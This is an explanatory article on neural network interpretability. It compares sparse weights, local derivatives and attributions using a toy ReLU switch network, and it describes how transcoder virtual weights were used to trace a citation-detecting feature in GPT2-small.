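# Sparse weights, sparse Jacobians and sparse attributions in neural network interpretability

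## Units, features and connections in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts turn its input into its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The usual product is a circuit, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines as a subgraph of the network consisting of meaningful units and the weighted edges between them.

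Olah and colleagues took their examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons detect curves at a particular angle, mainly by drawing on simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation form a small grid, in which the strong positive weights follow the shape of the curve. The researchers checked this reading by setting weights by hand to carry out the same algorithm, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

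A circuit is readable when few of its connections matter. In a large language model, almost everything connects to almost everything else, at least weakly, so researchers look for sparse descriptions of the model, in which most connections are absent. Methods define a connection differently, and the definition determines what the resulting circuit can explain. They also use different units, which may be single neurons, single coordinates of the model's internal state, or features that a separate algorithm has learned.

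### The residual stream and its layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers to which every layer adds something. A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In a simplified version of the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use, the stream x at one token position changes in two steps:

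x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine which token the model predicts next.

Layers only add to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and everything that earlier layers wrote. Layers also read the stream linearly. Each one begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix of input weights and ends by multiplying its result by a matrix of output weights. (A normalization step rescales the stream first, which complicates this only slightly.) Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to show how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between. They called these products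 virtual weights. For two single units, the equivalent is the dot product of the vector that the first writes and the vector that the second reads.

Individual coordinates of the stream have no special status, because the model behaves exactly the same if the stream and every matrix that touches it are rotated to match. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

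Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much a position takes from each earlier position. The head then applies a fixed matrix to the residual streams at those earlier positions and adds the results, weighted by the pattern, to the current position's stream. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the input, but if it is held constant, the whole head is linear. Many circuit methods hold it constant, so they don't explain why the head attended where it did.

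The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the stream by a matrix to get one number per neuron, then applies a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each number. It then multiplies the results by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. Most recent models use a gated version, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the stream. In both versions the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons, unlike the coordinates of the stream, a natural place to look for meaning.

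### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and circuits that contain them quickly become hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the edge between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

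The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks. Their model squeezes a list of features x into a smaller vector Wx and then tries to recover the list:

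x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure how much these directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. With five features and two dimensions, the model keeps only the two most important features if all five are active most of the time. If each feature is rarely active, the model stores more of them, and can fit all five by arranging their directions as the corners of a pentagon.

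Superposition is useful as long as features are rarely active at the same time. For example, suppose five features are represented by unit vectors arranged in a regular pentagon. When one feature is active with value 1, it produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias removes the 0.31, leaving only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active with value 1, the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62, while the two active ones have readings of only 0.19 each.

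Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Ordinary language-model training minimizes this loss, so it favors the neuron that fires for two features.

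So instead of changing the model, most researchers learn a better set of units afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared error between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty on the size of the activations f(x) that pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of f(x) is one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They found the typical feature far easier to interpret than a neuron. Later versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations, or with a learned threshold for each feature.

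### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the model. It does not describe how the MLP turned one vector into the next. The transcoder, which Dunefsky and colleagues developed for this purpose, has almost the same equations:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP. The difference lies in the loss:

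L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term compares the transcoder's output with the MLP's output, whereas an autoencoder's loss compares its output with its input, x. The second term sums the feature activations, and λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. The transcoder therefore learns to approximate the MLP's input-to-output map using a wide layer of sparsely active features. Feature i reads from the stream with its encoder vector, row i of W_enc, and writes to the stream with its decoder vector, column i of W_dec.

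*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds its circuits from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in this transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can do what would otherwise take a chain of near-copies in successive layers. A replacement model is a copy of a model with some parts replaced by sparse, more readable ones, such as transcoders, that imitate them.

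In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reopened the question of whether circuits need learned features. They noticed that earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, after the second matrix, where the coordinates have no special status. When they used the neuron activations instead, circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

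In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. Such features account for around half of all feature activations in late layers, and the remaining features vary more from one training run to another. Neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, though not at weaker ones, so the older view that neurons are uninterpretable was too pessimistic. Transcoders still have a clear advantage on narrow concepts. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

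### Why sparse activations leave dense connections

All these dictionaries make activations sparse, often extremely so. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs with up to about a million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, aiming for between 10 and 150 features to be active on a given token. Sparse activations do not guarantee small circuits, because a rarely active feature can still have connections to everything.

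If an MLP has one SAE on its input and another on its output, nearly every input feature is connected to nearly every output feature. This is because each input feature is a direction that affects many neurons, and each output feature receives contributions from many neurons. The strength of each connection also depends on the input, since other active features help determine which neurons fire. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an input feature for Polish surnames that drives an output feature on one prompt. That finding doesn't establish whether English surnames would also drive it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

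Transcoders remove the second difficulty for direct connections, because the virtual weight between two of their features is the same for every input. The first difficulty remains because tens of thousands of encoder and decoder vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other in a stream with a few thousand dimensions. Most pairs of features therefore have at least a small nonzero virtual weight.

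*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person can reason about a Python function that takes 5 arguments and returns one variable, but that a function with 32,000 arguments is close to impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. An SAE dictionary for a model with a 1,000-dimensional stream has roughly 32,000 features, so an output feature that depends on every input feature is a function with about that many arguments.

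The comparison is fair for understanding the function in general, but less so for explaining a single call. The SAEs in the experiments keep 32 features active per token, so each call passes zero for all but 32 of the arguments. Different calls have different nonzero arguments, so describing the function over many calls still requires the full list.

Even a single prompt can involve far too many features and connections to read. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token position, and the graph of contributions between them can reach millions of edges on a short prompt. Twenty tokens would give about 2,000 active features and nearly two million pairs, many of which the model can connect. In the experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) on Gemma-2-2B, between about 10,700 and 31,100 of 425,984 SAE features received a nonzero attribution on each example,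 or only 2.5% to 7.3% of the dictionary.

Researchers who call connections sparse may mean any of three things. If the weights are sparse, most pairs of units have little or no weight between them, whatever the input. If the Jacobian, the matrix of local derivatives, is sparse, a small change in one unit at a particular input has little or no effect on most other units. If the attributions are sparse, only a few units contributed much to the others on a particular prompt. The kind of sparsity a circuit needs may depend on whether someone wants to read it from the weights alone or to find out why the model gave a particular answer.

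## Computing the weight, the local derivative and the attribution on one network

A network with three inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how far static weights, local derivatives and attributions can disagree. In general form, such a network has one layer of ReLU units between its inputs x_1, …, x_n and a single output y:

h_j = w_j1 x_1 + … + w_jn x_n + b_j

y = v_1 ReLU(h_1) + … + v_m ReLU(h_m)

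Hidden unit j computes its pre-activation h_j and then applies the ReLU. The unit adds the same bias b_j for every input.

### The three formulas

The static weights are the numbers w_ji and v_j, which stay the same for every input once training ends. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) count an edge between two units wherever a weight matrix has a nonzero entry. No single matrix entry joins an input of this network to its output, but a static path, meaning a chain of nonzero weights, can. Input i has a static path to the output if w_ji and v_j are both nonzero for at least one hidden unit j.

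For the local derivative, it helps to write ReLU(h_j) as g_j h_j, where the gate g_j is 1 if h_j is positive and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the output with respect to input i is then a sum over the hidden units of outgoing weight times gate times incoming weight:

∂y/∂x_i = v_1 g_1 w_1i + … + v_m g_m w_mi

The weights in this sum are fixed, but the gates depend on the input, so the derivative does too. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) applies the same idea to deeper ReLU networks by writing the output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value times every weight and gate on the path, so a single closed gate removes that path's contribution.

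The attribution of input i is its activation times its local derivative:

A_i = x_i × ∂y/∂x_i

Dunefsky and colleagues call this quantity input-times-gradient. As long as the gates keep their current values, the network is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant, so the attributions nearly add up to the output. What they leave out is the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the sum is exact for any ReLU network if each bias gets an attribution as well, computed the same way. For the network above, this means

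y = A_1 + … + A_n + v_1 g_1 b_1 + … + v_m g_m b_m

The weight and the derivative differ only because of the ReLU. The path from input i to the pre-activation h_j is linear, so the derivative is w_ji at every input and the attribution is x_i w_ji. Ameisen and colleagues define the edges of their graphs this way, as the source feature's activation times a weight into the target's pre-activation, which requires holding attention patterns constant. Virtual weights between transcoder features also don't depend on the input.

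### A switch between two inputs

Consider a network that passes on one of two data inputs, a1 or a2, depending on a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

y = ReLU(a1 − 10s) + ReLU(a2 − 10(1 − s))

The data inputs lie between 0 and 10. At s = 0, the second unit subtracts 10 from a2, which pushes it below zero, and y equals a1. At s = 1, the same thing happens to a1, and y equals a2. Multiplying out the brackets gives the pre-activations in standard form:

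h_1 = a1 − 10s

h_2 = a2 + 10s − 10

Both outgoing weights are 1, and the only nonzero bias is the −10 in h_2. All three inputs have a static path to y: a1 through the first hidden unit, a2 through the second, and s through both.

Now let a1 = 2 and a2 = 3. At s = 0, the pre-activations are 2 and −7, so only the first gate is open. At s = 1, they are −8 and 3, and only the second gate is open. Putting these gates into the formulas gives:

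| | a1 | a2 | s | bias (−10) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into h_1 and h_2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −10, 10 | | |
| Derivatives at s = 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | |
| Attributions at s = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Derivatives at s = 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | |
| Attributions at s = 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | −10 | 3 |

Each row of attributions adds up to y, as it should. At s = 0, all of the attribution goes to a1, which is a fair account of where the number 2 came from. The switch determined which input reached the output, but its attribution is necessarily zero because the formula multiplies the derivative by the switch's activation, which is zero.

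At s = 1, the switch gets an attribution of 10, more than three times the output. Setting s back to 0 would lower y by only 1, from 3 to 2. The rest of the 10 cancels the bias. Without the bias, the input attributions add up to 13.

The static weights can also mislead if a researcher multiplies the weight matrices together and ignores the ReLU. The two paths from s then contribute −10 and +10, which sum to zero, while a1 and a2 each get 1. As a result, s would appear to be disconnected from the network, even though it is the one input that controls it.

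One might suspect that the zero attribution comes from representing a choice by the number 0. Suppose instead that two separate inputs represent the choice, t1 = s and t2 = 1 − s, so that one of them is always active:

y = ReLU(a1 − 10t1) + ReLU(a2 − 10t2)

When a1 is selected, t1 is 0 and t2 is 1. The attribution of t1 to y is zero because t1 is inactive, and that of t2 is zero because t2 closes the gate on its only path to the output. The awkward values of 10 and −10 no longer appear, but t1 and t2, the inputs that make the selection, both have zero attribution whichever way they are set.

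The influence of t2 appears one step earlier, in its attribution to the pre-activation h_2. This attribution is 1 × −10 = −10, which is why the second unit is off. A graph shows this influence only if it includes the inactive unit, and the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues omit inactive features by default. The researchers met this problem in a language model with "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the prompt contains a known name. To explain why the model answered, they needed a feature that was missing from the graph. They found it by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name such as Michael Jordan and one about an unknown name such as Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one prompt from each pair.

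### From small changes to real ones

At s = 0, the derivative of y with respect to s is −10. Extrapolating linearly to s = 1 predicts that y will fall from 2 to −8, which is impossible for a sum of two ReLUs. In fact, y rises to 3. The derivative is correct at s = 0, but the extrapolation gets both the sign and the size of the change wrong.

The derivative holds only until a gate changes. If s could take values between 0 and 1, y would fall from 2 to 0 as s went from 0 to 0.2 (slope −10), stay at 0 until s reached 0.7 (slope 0), and then climb to 3 at s = 1 (slope +10). The average slope over the whole interval is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = +1, which equals the real change in y.

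Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, averages derivatives in this way along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. With the same data in both inputs and s = 0 as the baseline, the switch's attribution is 1 at s = 1 and 0 at s = 0. With s = 1 as the baseline, the attribution at s = 0 is −1. The researcher therefore has to know beforehand which alternative is worth comparing with the actual input.

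Srinivas and Fleuret object that the integrated gradients result also depends on what the function does far from the point being explained. In their example, the output is 3x_1 + x_2 when both inputs are above 1, and x_1 + 3x_2 when both are below. At the point (4, 4), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 10 to the first input and 6 to the second. At (1.5, 1.5), it assigns 2.5 and 3.5, which reverses the order even though the output is three times as sensitive to the first input at both points. They prove that no method with one score per input can, in general, both account for the whole output and depend only on the linear piece that contains the point. A linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, including the constant, so D scores are too few to describe it.

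In language models, how often derivatives mislead depends on what they are used to predict. Farnik and colleagues studied pairs of features on either side of an MLP in Pythia-410m, a small open language model. They subtracted 1 from the input feature's activation (the median was 2.5) and measured the change in the output feature. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the change was almost exactly the size the derivative implied.

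Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found much worse results with a more demanding test. Li set one active feature to zero and used derivatives to predict the change in all the features at the next layer. The test used TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the k highest. On a pair for Pythia-70M that keeps 16 of 32,768 features, the median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Across five public pairs of SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases, and a calculation that keeps the old selection misses these changes.

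These results are compatible. Farnik and colleagues looked at one pair at a time and checked whether the relationships were linear using features that were already active. Li counted every feature in the later dictionary, including those inactive before the intervention. The selection rule also matters. A feature that enters a TopK selection jumps from zero to roughly the lowest score that the SAE keeps, and features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change on average. With a ReLU, a feature that crosses zero grows smoothly from there, and such features accounted for only 5% of the change on the one ReLU pair that Li tested. The switch therefore shows how badly a derivative can fail in a ReLU network, but its weights of 10 probably make the failure far larger than is typical.

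Li's remedy applies the predicted changes to every score, including those of inactive features, and then selects features again. This lowered the median error on the same pair from 0.739 to 0.121. In the switch network, the equivalent is to update both pre-activations and apply the ReLU again. Flipping s from 0 to 1 changes h_1 from 2 to −8 and h_2 from −7 to 3, so y is 0 + 3 = 3, which is the correct output. This works because it uses the weight from s to h_2, which the derivative at s = 0 omits because the ReLU on h_2 is inactive there. Li proved that the remedy is exact whenever the scores change linearly with the intervention, as they do here.

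The corrected predictions were more accurate for the features themselves, but not for the model's output. When Li wrote the predicted features back into the model, the corrected ones were worse than the uncorrected ones at predicting how the model's preference for the right verb form would change. This result supports the advice in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, to check important attributions by intervening on the model.

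### What each kind of zero implies

Sparsity means that many values are zero, so it matters what a zero weight, local derivative or attribution implies about the other two. In the table, "everywhere" means at every possible input.

| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no static path | The derivative and the attribution are zero everywhere | Yes. Every term in the sum contains a weight of zero. |
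| The derivative is zero at one input | The attribution is zero at that input | Yes. It is the activation times zero. |
| The attribution is zero at one input | The derivative is zero at that input | No. At s = 0, the switch has attribution 0 and derivative −10. |
| The derivative is zero at one input | The derivative is zero at other inputs | No. For a2 it is 0 at s = 0 and 1 at s = 1. |
| The derivative is zero at one input | A larger change would have no effect | No. At s = 0.5, y is flat in all three inputs, but moving s to either end changes it. |
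| The derivative and the attribution are zero everywhere | There is no static path | No. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has two paths from x, which always cancel. |

The first row shows the main advantage of static weights. If there is no path from a unit to the output, the output does not depend on that unit for any input, so no further inputs need testing. Measuring derivatives or attributions cannot guarantee this, however many prompts are covered. If s = 0 in every example of a dataset, the switch's attribution is zero on all of them, but the network would still behave differently on an example with s = 1.

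In *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, Hill and Dalle (2025) make a similar distinction for software that finds which entries of a Jacobian can be nonzero. They separate local patterns, which apply to one input, from global patterns, which must cover every input. A ReLU's global pattern always records a dependence, because the gate is open for some inputs. Its local pattern records one only if the gate is open at the current input. The switch's global pattern has three entries, but at s = 0 its local pattern has two, a1 and s.

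Their method follows dependences through the program without tracking the size of each derivative, so it cannot detect paths that cancel. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), it would report that the output may depend on x. Reporting an extra dependence is safer than missing one, because a sparsity pattern with an extra entry still leads to correct derivatives. Similarly, a static path is evidence that one unit may affect another.

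The fifth row often causes trouble in practice because functions that level off are common. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the derivative and the attribution are both zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) addresses the same problem for hidden units by taking derivatives at every point between a baseline and the input, including points where the curve still has a slope.

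Second derivatives are another possible remedy. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that first derivatives can vanish where a larger change would still matter, so they include second derivatives in their score for how much each token influences a prediction. Their example is log(1 + e^h), a smooth version of the ReLU. At h = −10 its slope is about 0.00005, so a prediction based on the slope alone is that raising h by 12 would increase the output by less than 0.001. The real increase is about 2.1. But the second derivative at h = −10 is about as small as the first, and for an ordinary ReLU it is exactly zero on both sides of the kink. Their score also includes a part computed by masking a token and running the model again, which could detect such an effect because masking makes the larger change directly.

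### More inputs and more layers

The switch extends to any number of data inputs if each has its own selector:

y = ReLU(a_1 − 10t_1) + … + ReLU(a_n − 10t_n)

The selector t_i is 0 for the chosen data input and 1 for all the others. With n = 1,000, all 2,000 of the network's inputs have a static path to the output through the weights. Whichever data input is chosen, only its gate is open, so only two local derivatives are nonzero (1 for that input and −10 for its selector), and only one attribution is nonzero.

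All 2,000 are needed, because removing any of them would give wrong answers for some input. Yet each run of the network has a very short explanation. Large models can have this structure too. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, so it uses only a small part of its weights at a time. Gao and colleagues still class such models as dense, because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

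The opposite combination, sparse weights with dense dependence, appears when layers are stacked. If every unit takes input from 10 units in the layer below, an output three layers up can depend on 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 inputs. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, each weight matrix is 99% zeros, but there may be a path from every input to every output.

Whether an output can reach every input depends on the wiring. If each unit picks its 10 sources at random, some paths lead back to the same inputs, and an output reaches about 620 of the 1,000 on average. A fourth layer brings this to nearly all of them. A regular design can connect every output to all 1,000 inputs with only three layers. The units in each layer are numbered from 000 to 999. The first layer of weights connects units whose numbers differ at most in the first digit, the second layer those that differ at most in the second,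 and the third those that differ at most in the third. Each unit then has 10 sources, and exactly one path joins each input to each output.

Researchers who want sparse networks for efficiency deliberately look for wiring like this. *Deep Expander Networks* (2017) chooses each unit's sources at random because the resulting graphs are sparse but well connected, and *Neural Network Topologies for Sparse Training* (2018) proposes designs that guarantee this connectivity. Such wiring makes a circuit harder to read, because a unit with few direct connections can still trace back to very many inputs.

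This qualifies a remark by Farnik and colleagues that a sparse computational graph implies a sparse Jacobian, but that the reverse does not hold. The implication holds if the graph's edges run directly from the input features to the output features, but it can fail if there are layers in between.

Closed gates reduce the number of paths that matter at any one time. Gao and colleagues allow about one in four activations to be nonzero in their models. If each hidden unit in the three-layer example were active one time in four, independently of the others, a path through two of them would be open one time in 16, and about 62 of the 1,000 paths would carry a nonzero derivative. If only a quarter of the inputs were also active, about 16 paths would carry a nonzero attribution.

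### Sparse out of how many

A sparsity percentage means little without the total number of entries. Hill and Dalle tested their software on a simulated chemical reaction on a grid, where each output depends on six inputs. The Jacobian is 91.67% zeros with 72 inputs and 99.99% zeros with 73,728, but a person trying to understand one output would have six inputs to examine in either case.

The effect is far stronger between two SAEs with 32,000 features each, of which 32 are active on a token. The full Jacobian has 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a billion. At most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them can be nonzero, because a nonzero entry must join an active input feature to an active output feature. So at least 99.9999% of the Jacobian is zero even without a penalty that encourages sparse connections. To exclude these zeros, Farnik and colleagues measure density as a percentage of the 1,024 entries.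 If training left 100 of those entries with a noticeable size, the density would be about 10% by their measure and 0.00001% of the full matrix.

Some of the zeros outside this block result from the choice of function to differentiate. Farnik and colleagues differentiate a function that includes the rule for selecting the 32 active input features, which sets the derivative for every inactive input feature to zero. Without that rule, many of those derivatives would be nonzero. The same convention would change the switch's derivative at s = 0 from −10 to zero, so the switch would be missing from the derivatives as well as the attributions.

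Even within the block of 1,024, exact zeros are rare, because most language models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so a neuron's gate becomes a slope that is seldom exactly zero. Researchers therefore count the entries above a threshold such as 0.01, and the count depends on the scale of the features. Doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder vector doesn't change the model's computation, but it halves the feature's outgoing weights and derivatives while leaving its attributions the same. Li scales every decoder vector to length 1 so that features from different SAEs are comparable.

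The same caution applies to static weights. Gao and colleagues can make a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, which lowers the percentage that are nonzero without removing any connections. The number of connections per unit better reflects how much a reader of the circuit has to follow.

Percentages for a single token also don't determine how many connections the model uses overall, because each token can have a different block of up to 1,024 derivatives. If no two blocks overlapped, a million tokens would be enough to cover all of the roughly one billion pairs. Real blocks overlap heavily because some features are often active together, but a model whose Jacobian is almost entirely zero on every token can still use a very large number of connections across a dataset.

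## Reading a circuit from the weights of a transcoder

Collecting connections one token at a time may never produce a complete list, so a circuit that is meant to hold for every input needs quantities that don't change with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the attribution between two transcoder features is the product of a number that depends on the prompt and one that doesn't. They used the number that doesn't depend on the prompt to work out what individual features respond to in GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model.

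### Splitting an attribution in two

Take feature i in an early transcoder and feature j in a later one. Let d_i be the decoder vector of i, which is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and let e_j be the encoder vector of j, which is the direction it reads. The pre-activation of j is

h_j = e_j · x_mid + b_j

The early transcoder's share of the stream x_mid is each feature's activation times its decoder vector, added up over all its features. The dot product of e_j with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the part of h_j that comes from feature i is

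attribution of i to j = z_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i(x) depends on the input, but the dot product d_i · e_j, called the virtual weight, is fixed after training. Multiplying the later transcoder's encoder matrix by the earlier one's decoder matrix gives the virtual weights for all pairs of features.

The formula is this short because of two simplifications. First, the normalization step before each MLP rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the input, but Dunefsky and colleagues treat that factor as a constant on each prompt. Second, the formula covers only the direct route from feature i to feature j. Feature i may also influence j through layers in between, and a researcher has to trace those routes one step at a time.

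In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same product of decoder and encoder vectors and called the property edge invariance.

### Why autoencoders around a real MLP don't allow the split

Suppose that a researcher keeps the original MLP and trains one SAE on its input and another on its output. Feature i now has a direction d_i in the MLP's input, and feature j has an encoder vector e_j that reads the MLP's output. The attribution becomes

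z_i(x) × (e_j · J(x) d_i)

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the MLP at input x. As in the switch network, this derivative depends on which gates are open, so the second factor changes with the input just as the first one does.

Suppose, for example, that a feature for Polish surnames reaches an output feature through two neurons, and that the product of the weights is 2 along the first route and −1.5 along the second. With both gates open, the derivative is 0.5. If the rest of the sentence closes the second gate, the derivative is 2, and if it closes the first gate instead, the derivative is −1.5. Measuring the derivative on one prompt therefore gives little information about its value on the next. GPT2-small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and their smooth activation function also allows every slope between 0 (closed) and 1 (open).

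A transcoder avoids the problem because its ReLU sits between the encoder and the decoder of the same feature. Everything between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, apart from the rescaling and the attention patterns. Computing two dot products is then enough to check whether English surnames would activate a feature that Polish surnames activate.

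In GPT2-small, the two layer 0 features with the largest virtual weights into feature 21046 of layer 6 are 16382 and 5468. The first responds to pieces of Polish and similar surnames, such as "kowski" and "owicz", and the second to English surnames such as Hawkins and Robertson. Both kinds of name increase the activation of the layer 6 feature, and finding this did not require a prompt containing either.

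The virtual weight is how much one feature changes the input to another per unit of activation. Whether the second feature fires also depends on its bias and on the other active features. Ge and colleagues say that if the main contributor to a feature becomes active again on a new input, the feature will probably fire again, unless features with negative weights into it have also become active.

### The procedure, step by step

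The researcher first ranks all features of an earlier layer by their virtual weight into the feature of interest.

The second step extends the ranking to earlier token positions. Let W_OV be the fixed matrix that an attention head applies to the stream at earlier positions. For feature i at position s and feature j at position t, the attribution through the head is

z_i(x_s) × (attention from t to s) × (e_j · W_OV d_i)

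The last factor again depends only on weights. It is the virtual weight from the first formula with W_OVᵀe_j in place of e_j. This vector works like an encoder vector at the earlier position, so the researcher can carry it back through further heads in the same way.

The third step, the de-embedding, takes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector e_j with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to score how strongly each token directly activates the feature. Replacing e_j with W_OVᵀe_j scores how strongly each token would activate the feature if the head attended to it. De-embeddings are most useful for features in layer 0, where the residual stream still consists mostly of the token's own embedding.

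The last step is a recursive search on a particular prompt. It starts from one active feature, computes the attribution of every earlier feature at every position, and keeps the k largest. For each feature it keeps, it uses that feature's encoder vector to find the k largest contributors to it. It keeps the best k of the resulting k² paths and repeats until the paths are long enough. Merging the paths gives a graph, with extra nodes for transcoder error, biases and the paths that the search dropped.

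The recursion works because each transcoder feature has an encoder vector at the MLP's input and a decoder vector at its output. An SAE feature at the MLP's output has a direction there but no matching encoder vector at the input, so the recursion cannot continue from it.

| Step | Quantity | Does it need a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weights | d_i · e_j | No |
| Value path of a head | e_j · W_OV d_i | No, but the attention pattern does |
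| De-embedding | e_j with each token's embedding | No |
| Attribution | Activation times virtual weight, times attention if a head is involved | Yes |
| Recursive search | Largest attributions, path by path | Yes |

### A blind study of feature 355

Dunefsky and colleagues tested these tools in what they call blind case studies, where they tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. Researchers usually interpret features by reading such text, which makes it easy to see the pattern they already expect. In these studies, the team could not see the tokens of any prompt. They could still compute activations and attributions on a prompt by referring to its number in the dataset, and they could use anything that followed from the weights.

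Their most detailed case study is of feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT2-small, which they chose only because it was the 300th feature in that transcoder that ever fires. They took the first input from a list of those on which it fires most strongly. Its activation there was 11.91 at token 37. The recursive search on this input found contributions from token 37 and several earlier tokens. The search gave only the index numbers of the contributing features, so the researchers used de-embeddings and virtual weights to find out what those features respond to.

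| Token position | Contributing features | What the weights show |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10109 in layer 0 | Opening parenthesis |
| 35 | 21046 in layer 6 | Surnames |
| 36 | 13196 in layer 0 | Years, such as 1966 and 1973 |
| 37 | 16632 and 9188 in layer 0, 11831 in layer 6 | Semicolons |

The de-embeddings identified the layer 0 features directly. Identifying the layer 6 features also required tracing their largest virtual weights back to layer 0 features, and those features to tokens. For example, the largest virtual weights into feature 11831 come from the same two semicolon features that were active at token 37.

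The combination of an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside academic citations, such as the one in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". A second input showed a similar pattern, plus a small contribution from a layer 0 feature whose top tokens include "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", an academic publisher.

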